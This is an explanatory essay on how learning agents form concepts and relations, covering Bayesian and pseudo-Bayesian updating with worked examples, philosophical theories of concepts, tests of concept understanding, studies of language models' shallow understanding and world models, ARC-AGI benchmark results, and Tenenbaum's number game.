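# Concepts and Their Relations in Learning Agents, and Whether Pseudo-Bayesian Methods Can Capture Them

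## What are concepts, relations and beliefs in a learning agent?

A learning agent builds a model of the world from observations and uses it to predict what will happen and choose what to do. A toddler is a learning agent, and so is a household robot with a camera and a gripper. To predict well, the agent seems to need concepts, such as *dog*, *ball* or *debt*, and some knowledge of how they relate, such as that dogs chase balls and that somebody owes each debt. One influential account of how an agent could represent this knowledge uses Bayesian probability theory. On this account, the agent assigns probabilities to many possible descriptions of the world and updates them as evidence comes in. Researchers disagree about how well this account fits concepts, and about whether a partly Bayesian version would do better.

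Picture the robot in a house with a dog and a good many balls. A concept, as the word is meant here, is a reusable part of the agent's model that sorts cases and supports inferences about them. With the concept *ball* the robot can class a tennis ball with a beach ball, and can expect a ball it has never met to roll at a push. Sorting is not enough by itself. A camera filter that lights up at anything round also sorts things, but nothing further follows from its lighting up. A relation is a link between concepts, or between things, that the agent can use in inference: "is a kind of", "causes", "is larger than", "chases". A robot whose model contains "dogs chase balls" can foresee that a throw will send the dog across the kitchen, and can hold back the soup. The concepts and relations together make up the agent's conceptual structure. (Philosophers have rival theories of what possessing a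 concept consists in, and this working definition leaves most of that quarrel open.)

Knowledge can be divided among concepts in more than one way. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explainer on the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how minds form abstractions, gives the example that a ball flies through the air in one piece. Many other objects do too, so that fact probably shouldn't be stored under *ball*. Oranges could be classed under balls or under fruit. The explainer leaves open how far the world settles such questions and how far each mind decides for itself.

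### Why "this ball" is already an inference

The robot's camera measures brightness and its gripper measures force, but no sensor directly detects a ball. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity in a model that isn't observed directly, so the agent has to infer it from what it does observe. The standard example is intelligence, which models posit to explain test scores and other proxies.

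The general concept *ball* is latent because no one can see it. It is a set of rough expectations, for instance that balls are more or less round and usually bounce. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that a particular ball is latent too, even when it is in plain view. The agent receives a stream of visual and perhaps tactile data and constructs a single object from it, ignoring almost everything about the atoms. The robot gets a different patch of pixels from each side of the room, and none once the ball rolls behind the sofa, yet a useful model contains one ball throughout.

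Even perceiving the roundness takes inference. Michael Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024) gives the example of shading. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same pattern of light and dark. People see a bump, and the usual explanation is that the visual system assumes light comes from overhead.

Treating concepts as latents also suggests a way to handle borderline cases. In the discussion under Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), several readers proposed that a category is a cluster of similar cases and that an agent can be uncertain whether a borderline case belongs to it. One participant objected that sometimes there is nothing to be uncertain about. For example, if a friend says that humanity will be extinct in a century but has never considered whether uploaded minds would count, no hidden fact settles what the friend meant. The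 reply was that someone who knows every physical fact can still be uncertain about a latent, and that the latent can still be useful for prediction. This requires no change to the mathematics, but it stretches the ordinary idea that uncertainty is ignorance of something.

### Beliefs as numbers

Suppose a round, orange-coloured thing lies on the kitchen table and the robot considers only two hypotheses, a rubber ball and an orange. Kitchens hold more oranges than balls, so it starts with a belief of 0.3 in the ball and 0.7 in the orange. These starting weights are its prior. Then the thing rolls off the table and bounces. Say that balls bounce like that nine times in ten, and oranges one time in ten. Bayes' rule gives the belief in a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

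P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the bounce | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
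| Ball | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.794 |
| Orange | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.206 |

The products sum to 0.34, which is P(E). One bounce has moved the odds from 7 to 3 against the object being a ball to nearly 4 to 1 in favour.

Rescorla separates two things that are often both called "Bayes' rule". The first is an equation, a theorem about probabilities held at one moment. The second is a norm for changing those probabilities, which philosophers call Conditionalization: once you learn E, your new belief in H should equal your old P(H | E). The theorem alone doesn't require the robot to change its beliefs when it sees the bounce. If the robot saw the bounce and reset both hypotheses to 0.5, its probabilities would still be coherent, but it would have violated Conditionalization. Most loosely Bayesian methods differ from exact Bayesian methods in how they update beliefs.

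### A network of three variables

A Bayesian network organises beliefs about several things in a diagram, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. For example, a network might have the variables Kind (ball or orange), Bounce (yes or no) and Chase (whether the dog chases the thing), with only two arrows, from Kind to Bounce and from Kind to Chase. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. For the Chase table, suppose the dog chases eight in ten balls and two in ten oranges.

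Before the bounce, the robot's forecast that the dog will chase the thing is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Afterwards it is 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.2, or about 0.68. The bounce changes this forecast through the latent variable Kind, although no arrow directly joins bouncing and chasing. If the robot learned for certain that the thing was a ball, the forecast would be 0.8 whether or not the robot had seen the bounce.

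A concept also reduces the number of probabilities an agent needs. For three yes-or-no variables, a full probability table requires seven numbers and the network requires five. With twenty observable features that depend only on Kind, the full table requires 2,097,151 numbers and the network requires 41.

The arrows themselves may be wrong. Perhaps the dog chases anything that bounces, whether or not it is a ball, in which case an arrow should run from Bounce to Chase. The robot could find out by comparing balls that bounced with balls that lay still. Inferring which variables and links a model should contain, along with the numbers, is called structure learning. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* fits it into the same scheme by treating the model as one more variable, on which every example depends, and by letting the candidate models differ in structure as well as in their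 parameters. The network still covers only one dog and one object, whereas the agent should be able to apply the pattern "dogs chase balls" to any dog and any ball.

### Exact and pseudo-Bayesian inference

The blog post *Advantages and Disadvantages of Bayesian Learning* reduces exact Bayesian learning to three steps: specifying a prior over models of the world, using Bayes' law to update it on everything observed, and predicting with the resulting posterior. The models under consideration form the hypothesis space. To predict, the agent averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, as the robot did to reach 0.68. This average is called the posterior predictive distribution.

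The exact posterior can be hard to compute because P(E) is a sum over every hypothesis. For ball and orange, that sum has two terms. But thirty yes-or-no questions about the room have more than a billion joint answers, and the robot has to go through them all unless the structure of the network lets it break the sum into pieces. Rescorla notes that outside special cases, computing the exact posterior may take more time and memory than any realistic agent has. Statisticians then approximate it. One popular family of algorithms, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws a long run of samples in which each hypothesis eventually appears about as often as its posterior probability.

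"Pseudo-Bayesian" here means any method that revises graded beliefs by evidence but departs from exact conditioning on one fixed prior. The term has no single agreed definition. It covers both approximations to the exact posterior and rules designed to produce something else. One simple rule of the second kind raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 0.5, the robot's belief in the ball after the bounce is 0.56 instead of 0.79. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) observes that η = 1 is ordinary Bayes and that nothing is learned at η = 0.

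*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) goes further and replaces the likelihood with a loss, a score for how badly each hypothesis fits the data. Ordinary Bayes is the special case where the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that a posterior of this kind need not come from conditioning any joint probability model of the data. But if losses add up over observations and the learning rate stays fixed, the agent still reaches the same beliefs whether it takes the data one at a time or all together.

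Other authors use "pseudo-Bayesian" more narrowly, and in conflicting ways. The economist Chen Zhao, in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (2022), reserves it for rules that satisfy three axioms and handle news of the form "A is at least as likely as B". For example, someone might think a die is fair and then hear that a 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 combined. Exact conditioning can't handle this news, because the person's prior covers only rolls of the die, not what people might say about it. Zhao's "conservative" rule moves just enough probability from 3, 4 and 5 to 1 to make the two sides equal, at one third each, and leaves 2 and 6 unchanged. When the news is that some event happened, it gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

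In robust statistics, *General Robust Bayes Pseudo-Posterior* (2017) uses "pseudo-posterior" for a posterior that the statistician has altered to reduce the damage from contaminated data or a wrong model. *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior* (2018) applies "pseudo-Bayesian" to learning how to weight many weak predictors, with mathematical guarantees about how the weighted mixture will perform on new data. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) uses the term for a Bayesian method handicapped until it becomes frequentist, and therefore no longer Bayesian. The broad definition above would exclude this last usage, or at best include it as a marginal case.

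### Explicit and implicit structure

An engineer could build the three-variable network into the robot, with a slot in memory for Kind and a table for Chase. The structure would then be explicit, meaning that concepts and relations are separate, identifiable parts of the agent by design. The engineer could instead train a neural network on hours of video until it predicted the dog's movements, and then look for something in it that behaves like Kind. If the search succeeds, the structure is implicit, meaning that it can be recovered from the trained system although nobody put it there. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares the search to reading a compressed file. One can show the network a picture of a ball and note which units respond, but this is harder when the picture is crowded or when overlapping concepts share the same units.

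Rescorla uses "explicit" and "implicit" for a different distinction. Probabilities are encoded explicitly if the system lists each one separately, and implicitly if it stores a few numbers that determine them all. A robot that records a ball's position as a mean and a variance encodes its probabilities implicitly, but its structure is still explicit in the earlier sense because the designer chose the variable.

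### What it would mean to "capture" concepts

The claim that Bayesian methods capture an agent's concepts can be about the agent's behaviour, its internal workings, or the quality of its concepts. Evidence for one of these claims may be very poor evidence for another.

As a claim about behaviour, calling an agent Bayesian means that it acts as if it held certain beliefs and updated them by Bayes' rule. Such a claim can be trivially true. In an example Rescorla adapts from Daniel Dennett, a lectern could be said to stay put because it is confident that it already occupies the best spot in the universe. Pea plants are a more serious example. In an experiment by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, each plant had its roots split between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and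 more in the variable pot when it was low, which is much like what decision theory prescribes for a gambler. The philosopher Ned Block takes this as a warning that human perception might also follow Bayesian norms without representing any probabilities.

Rescorla defends the stronger claim that in many cases the mind really holds priors and computes approximate posteriors from them. One of Rescorla's arguments is that a changing prior explains how people's estimates shift with experience. When experimenters gave people combined visual and touch input that implied an unusual direction of light, their perception of shape soon shifted to match. In a navigation study, participants' estimates drifted towards the average of the distances they had recently encountered, although after a few training trials they received no feedback that could have rewarded the drift. Block replies that whatever simulates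 a prior might also simulate a change of prior. That is possible, but it is not yet a rival model with its own predictions, and Rescorla's position on perception seems stronger. It is less clear how much of this applies to concepts such as *dog* and *ball*. The cases Rescorla finds most impressive come from perception, motor control and navigation, where the models mostly estimate quantities the modeller has already picked out, such as speed or distance.

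Wentworth and Lorell, in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024), take a position between the two. They accept that a Bayesian agent behaves as if it listed every possible course of the world, reweighted each one at every observation, and computed the value of each action across the whole list. But they think many people wrongly picture its insides this way too. They expect the insides to be more like a program made of small causal models that call one another, so that one model of dogs and balls can serve for every dog and every ball. An observation changes the few models it bears on, and the change soon stops spreading. The bounce alters what the robot expects of the dog but not its beliefs about the plumbing. They also allow for stored results of earlier calculations, which can become outdated and contradict each other, so that even the agent's behaviour is only approximately Bayesian.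 They regard the updating algorithm for a large model as an open problem.

On this view, we should not expect to find a diagram with probability tables inside a brain or a neural network. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* calls the model "embedded" and applies the approach even to the bacterium *E. coli*, which natural selection has tuned to its surroundings and which surely does no causal reasoning. The weakness is that a theorist who can add shortcuts and stale caches at will can fit a Bayesian description to almost anything. The description is useful when the theorist fixes the model first and it then predicts mistakes as well as successes. For example, Rescorla discusses a model of motion perception that assumes a prior in favour of slow speeds. This prior implies that faint patterns should seem to move more slowly than vivid ones, and they do.

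Ngo, in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), doubts that the Bayesian ideal is much of a guide to real thinking. A gigantic lookup table that listed the best action for every possible history up to a million years long would match an ideal agent's behaviour without doing any reasoning. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian that simulates every possible universe is also a different sort of thing from a mind. One reader replied that good engine designers know about the perfectly efficient Carnot engine even though nobody can build one. Ngo's objection applies to the agent that lists every world. It has less force against Wentworth and Lorell's patchwork of small models, which is at least the kind of thing a brain could hold.

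Good predictions don't guarantee that the inference has arrived at the right concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two agents predicting the rolls of a biased die. One explains the rolls by a hidden bias, while the other treats them as correlated in a complicated way. The agents make identical predictions, but only the first has the concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell have proposed conditions for "natural" latent variables, which they expect different minds to share. Bayes' rule also doesn't require latent variables to correspond to real things. On their account, an agent that believed it lived inside Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would be a valid Bayesian agent despite being very confused.

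A hypothesis space can also leave out the true hypothesis. If the robot knows only balls and oranges and somebody brings home a balloon, it will keep dividing its belief between ball and orange however many balloons it sees. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* shows that in richer spaces, when every available model is somewhat wrong, standard updating can fail to converge even on the best of them. The paper proposes fixing this with a learning rate below 1.

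## What would show that an agent understands a concept?

Two agents can predict a biased die equally well even if only one of them has the concept of bias. So an agent's predictions on familiar data are not enough to show that it has a concept. What other evidence is needed depends on what a concept is, which philosophers and psychologists have long debated.

### What each theory requires of a learner

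On the oldest theory, known as the "classical" theory, a concept is a definition. For example, *bachelor* consists of *unmarried* and *man*, and a learner who has the concept checks each new case against both conditions. A large part of the theory's appeal is that the same two components would explain how people learn the concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But few concepts have agreed definitions. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later they have no accepted replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) also cites psychological evidence that people judge apples to be fruit more quickly than they judge plums to be. A definition that both satisfy equally well does not explain the difference.

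Prototype theory, which owes much to Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, replaces the definition with a set of typical features. Something is a fruit if it has enough of them, and apples have more than plums do. The learner then needs the features and some measure of similarity. In exemplar theory, the learner remembers individual balls instead of a summary and compares each new object with them. This preserves facts that an average would lose, such as that beach balls are big and light while golf balls are small and hard.

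Similarity explains people's quick judgments better than their considered ones, which it explains badly. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children say that it is still a dog. Psychologists who hold the "theory theory" explain this by likening concepts to the terms of a scientific theory. On this view, a child who has the concept *dog* has a rudimentary biological theory in which something hidden makes an animal a dog. Conceptual role theories in philosophy generalise the idea and identify a concept by the part it plays in inference. To have the concept *debt*, an agent must know roughly that borrowing creates a debt, that repayment ends it and that it is owed to somebody. It is hard to decide which beliefs help to fix a concept. If every belief about dogs does, no two people share the concept *dog*, because no two people believe exactly the same things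 about dogs.

Conceptual atomists, including Jerry Fodor, deny that such beliefs are part of the concept. They think *dog* gets its content from a causal connection with dogs. If they are right, an agent could have the concept and hold wildly false beliefs about dogs, so failing a test of inference wouldn't prove that it lacked the concept. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein instead identify a concept with an ability, such as telling cats from other things and drawing conclusions about cats. On their view, passing the tests is what having the concept amounts to. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer shows the appeal of looking at behaviour. It can make sense to say that the machine thinks it should get its queen out early, although the program contains no representation with that content.

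Many theorists now suspect that one kind of structure can't serve all these functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pluralist view on which a person uses a prototype of *cat* for fast sorting and a theory of cats for careful reasoning. Edouard Machery concludes that the two have so little in common that psychologists should drop the word "concept". Pluralism is the most useful of these positions for someone designing tests, because it predicts that an agent can have part of a concept. If so, a single score would hide which parts the agent has.

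### Five tests

Sorting is the simplest test. A tester shows the household robot objects it has never seen, such as a rugby ball, a globe and a round loaf, and asks which are balls. This ability is central to the prototype and exemplar theories. Passing shows that the robot has some rule that separates these cases, but not which one. If every ball in the test is round and nothing else is, a robot that checks only for roundness will pass, so a careful tester picks cases where the likely rules give different answers.

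We can test inference by telling the robot that a closed box contains a ball and asking what will happen if someone opens the box on a slope. We can test relations in the same way. An agent that believes Dave is taller than Cathy and Cathy is taller than Ben should conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. The agent might only be repeating an answer it has seen before, but using invented names and unfamiliar facts makes this less likely.

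The ability to combine concepts is harder to fake, because a tester can make up phrases that nobody has used. A learner can't have stored a typical example of "chairs bought on a Wednesday", because there isn't one, but anyone who has the component concepts understands the phrase. An agent that passes such a test can reuse its concepts, but it may not know everything about the combination, since some facts don't come from the parts. For example, people think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is.

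In an intervention test, the agent predicts what would happen if someone changed something. In the robot's kitchen, orange-coloured things seldom bounce, because most of them are oranges. If someone paints a tennis ball orange, a robot that has only learned which features go together will expect it to bounce less, while one that knows why balls bounce will expect no change. The altered dog is the same kind of test. However, each test covers only one causal link, and a robot that has watched people paint balls before could answer correctly from memory.

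Finally, one can test whether the agent applies the concept in a new domain. Somebody who learned about debt from bank loans might see that they owe a favour to a neighbour who has fed their cat for two weeks. Success is more convincing when the two domains look nothing alike. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the concept, know too little about the new domain or not notice that the concept applies. It is also hard to find a domain that is new to a language model trained on much of the internet.

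### John loves Mary

The best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind is based on how concepts combine. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this the systematicity of thought and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts. The thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, for loving and for Mary, arranged in a certain way. A mind that has these symbols and a way of arranging them can swap the names to think that Mary loves John.

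The networks of the time consisted of units that passed activity to one another through weighted links. An engineer could build one in which a unit stood for *John loves Mary* and nothing stood for *Mary loves John*. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that because networks allow this, they don't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. They accepted that a network could be built whose states had parts and whose processing was sensitive to those parts. But in their view, such a network would only implement the symbolic theory, much as transistors implement a program, and the explanation would still be in terms of symbols.

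According to this argument, if a network is systematic, the fact that it is a network doesn't explain why. This leaves open whether a network could handle both sentences.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, replied by training a standard network to combine known pieces in new ways. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives the network a changing stream of small tasks that require this skill. Word meanings differ from task to task, so memorising them helps little. The network has to work them out from a few examples and then apply them to new instructions. Baroni gives an everyday example in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, a note for the Catalan research institution ICREA. A network that knows "twice" and has just learned the verb "to tiktok" should immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

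People and networks then took the same tests. In one they followed instructions after seeing a few examples, and another was open-ended. Lake and Baroni added further tests of the biases people bring to such problems. They compared seven models. Symbolic models that assign probabilities to rules were perfectly systematic but rigid, while ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Lake and Baroni found that only the network with the special training was systematic and flexible enough to generalise as people do. In a New York University press release, Devitt reported that this network did as well as the human participants and sometimes better, and that both beat ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading language models of 2023.

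So a standard network can behave systematically, but it is less clear whether that answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. They could repeat their original complaint that the network is systematic only because of its training, and that different training would have made it behave differently. The most promising response is that people may also become systematic through learning, since every adult has had years of practice at combining words. Learning would then explain systematicity in both people and networks, and the symbolic theory would lose its advantage. The experiment makes this a serious possibility but can't show how children become systematic.

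The training doesn't need to be so specialised either. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes networks that reproduce human patterns of combination through in-context learning, in which they adapt to examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. This worked even where ordinary training of the weights failed. Large language models have the same ability, although they were trained on text and not on a curriculum of combination puzzles. The paper suggests that predicting a vast body of text already amounts to such a curriculum, because some passages can only be predicted by combining new ideas on the spot.

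### Models that define a concept and misuse it

Teachers assume that a student who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this assumption is safe. Take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same manner. Call the set of interpretations that people can have *F*ₕ. A keystone is then a minimal set of strings *S* with this property:

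if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation, so a short exam can test understanding of a whole concept. This holds only for interpretations in *F*ₕ. A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could agree with *f\** on the whole keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

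The team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen2-VL (72B), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones that met set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

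Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure score was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification score is twice the error rate, so that 1 equals guessing, which gets half the answers right. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27 or 28 answers in a hundred wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing examples, with a score of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL had the worst score on all three tasks, tying with DeepSeek-R1 on editing.

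In one exchange, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to supply a word that rhymed, and then recognised that its word didn't rhyme. A person with a mistaken idea of rhyme would have applied it consistently. To measure this inconsistency, researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether their output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is equivalent to guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. The average across nine models was 0.22.

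Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a procedure without human graders. A model answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. Disagreements between the answers and the grades gave a score of 0.62, where guessing would again score 1. They treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the procedure misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But this assumes that every disagreement reflects a failure to understand the concept, when a slip in arithmetic could also cause one.

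Requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition improved performance on ten further questions only modestly, which weakens the objection that a definition is too easy a keystone. A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't test people on the same items. Instead it gives examples of failures that, it argues, nobody who understood the concept would commit, which is weaker evidence. Some of the items also look contestable, such as forty posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting that behavioural scientists labelled for psychological bias.

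The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates, because a definition is text, and a language model can learn to produce it without learning to do anything else the definition would lead us to expect.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton could also calculate the force acting on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions thereby learns the forces acting on them. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On solar systems that were not in its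 training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

The researchers then gave the network the new task of predicting the forces on the same planets. They trained it further on a small share of the true forces, 1% for our own solar system, and had it predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where the *m*s are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had been using anything like this law should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five random samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample. In one, the force depends on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and three of the five leave out distance.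 The same program recovered Newton's law each time from the predictions of a model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit gives little evidence of that mass, and no network could infer the exact force from the orbit alone. This may explain some of the error, but not why distance, which the network could compute from the positions, is missing from the formulas.

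Behind this experiment is a general method that the paper calls an inductive bias probe. A world model groups inputs into states: two different sequences of moves in a board game, for example, may lead to the same board. The tester assigns random labels to states, trains the network further on a few labelled inputs and watches how it labels the rest. Over many repetitions, a network that thinks in terms of the state should do two things:

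- give the same label to inputs that share a state (the paper's R-IB measures how often it does);
- give different labels, often enough, to inputs in different states (D-IB measures this).

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the board game Othello and to a simple world in which an agent steps left or right along a line. They tested RNNs, LSTMs, transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2. All five networks made legal moves almost always on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello, but they made little use of the Othello board when they learned new tasks. The transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while a transformer not trained on them scored 0.71 and 0.84.

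The networks did learn something coarser, in that they tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal moves right. Grouping boards by their legal moves looks like a concept, since it is reusable and useful for the original task, though it isn't the one the researchers had in mind.

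These results show that a network can predict accurately without carrying the expected concept to a new task. They are weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept. Which moves will be legal later in the game depends on the whole board, so a network that keeps playing legally must be tracking more than the moves available now. Further training may just fail to use that information. Determining whether the concept is absent or only unused requires a separate kind of evidence, from inside the network.

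### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet devised the best-known tests of new concepts in AI systems, the ARC-AGI series. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it tests intervention as well as sorting and inference.

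In ARC-AGI-3, a solver scores higher by using fewer actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. At launch, people solved all 135 games, and every leading model scored below 1%.

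That gap closed within months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and standard set-up figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

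| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% (Astra version) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Smaller systems have caught up too. The winning entry in the foundation's yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25% with open-source software that runs offline.

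The difference between the last two columns shows how much a score depends on memory. OpenAI had found the same dependence in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its older history condensed. A low score can therefore mean that the model worked out a rule and then lost it. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if developers report them, but he rules out software built for the benchmark. An earlier trial shows why, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar one, and most of the understanding behind the high score was the engineers'.

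High scores may also reflect training on puzzles of the same type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares results on ARC-AGI-3 with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. But it failed a combination test, doing worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

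A model with a near-perfect score has still done something that many people doubted networks could do. It finished unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which means it formed a usable idea of their rules from very little evidence. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This arguably supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that thinking requires symbols built from parts, since the model succeeded by writing such symbols down. But the model is a neural network, and it devised the notation itself.

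The games draw only on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as objects, number and simple geometry. This makes the comparison between people and machines fair, but it leaves out concepts such as *debt*, which depend on many facts about what people expect of one another.

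## How does exact Bayesian inference learn concepts and the relations between them?

People can often learn a concept from a few examples, as players of the ARC-AGI games do when they work out a rule from a handful of moves. Many concepts fit any short list of examples, so the examples alone are never enough to identify the right one. A Bayesian learner chooses among the candidates using a hypothesis space, a prior and a likelihood. A guessing game about whole numbers shows what each contributes.

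### The number game

A program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and you see it accept 60, 80, 10 and 30. Most people conclude that it accepts multiples of ten, and they feel close to certain, even though the four numbers are also all even, multiples of five and below 81.

Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, gave puzzles of this kind to eight people and found that Bayesian inference predicts most of their answers. Each hypothesis is a set of numbers, and its likelihood is the probability of getting the examples if they were drawn at random from that set. There are 10 multiples of ten, so the chance of drawing these four is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. There are 50 even numbers, so the chance is (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The first likelihood is 625 times the second. If the concept were *even number*, it would be a strange coincidence that all four examples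 end in zero.

In general, if a set *h* has |*h*| members and contains all *n* examples, then

P(examples | *h*) = (1 / |*h*|)ⁿ

and the likelihood is 0 if the set misses any of them. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit, the smaller ones gain, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. For multiples of ten against even numbers it is 5 after one example, then 25, 125 and 625.

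To judge how likely a new number is to belong to the concept, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. The household robot used the same averaging to make its forecast about the dog. The table shows the calculation for a learner who considers only three hypotheses and starts with equal belief in each.

| | After 60 | After 60, 80, 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
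| Belief in "multiples of ten" | 0.588 | 0.940 |
| Belief in "multiples of five" | 0.294 | 0.059 |
| Belief in "even numbers" | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Probability that 20 belongs | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that 55 belongs | 0.294 | 0.059 |
| Probability that 42 belongs | 0.118 | 0.002 |

After one example, the learner's judgments are graded. It judges 20 more likely to belong to the concept than 55, and 55 more likely than 42. After four examples, its judgments are nearly all-or-none because its belief, at first spread across hypotheses, has become concentrated, not because it has switched to a different way of thinking.

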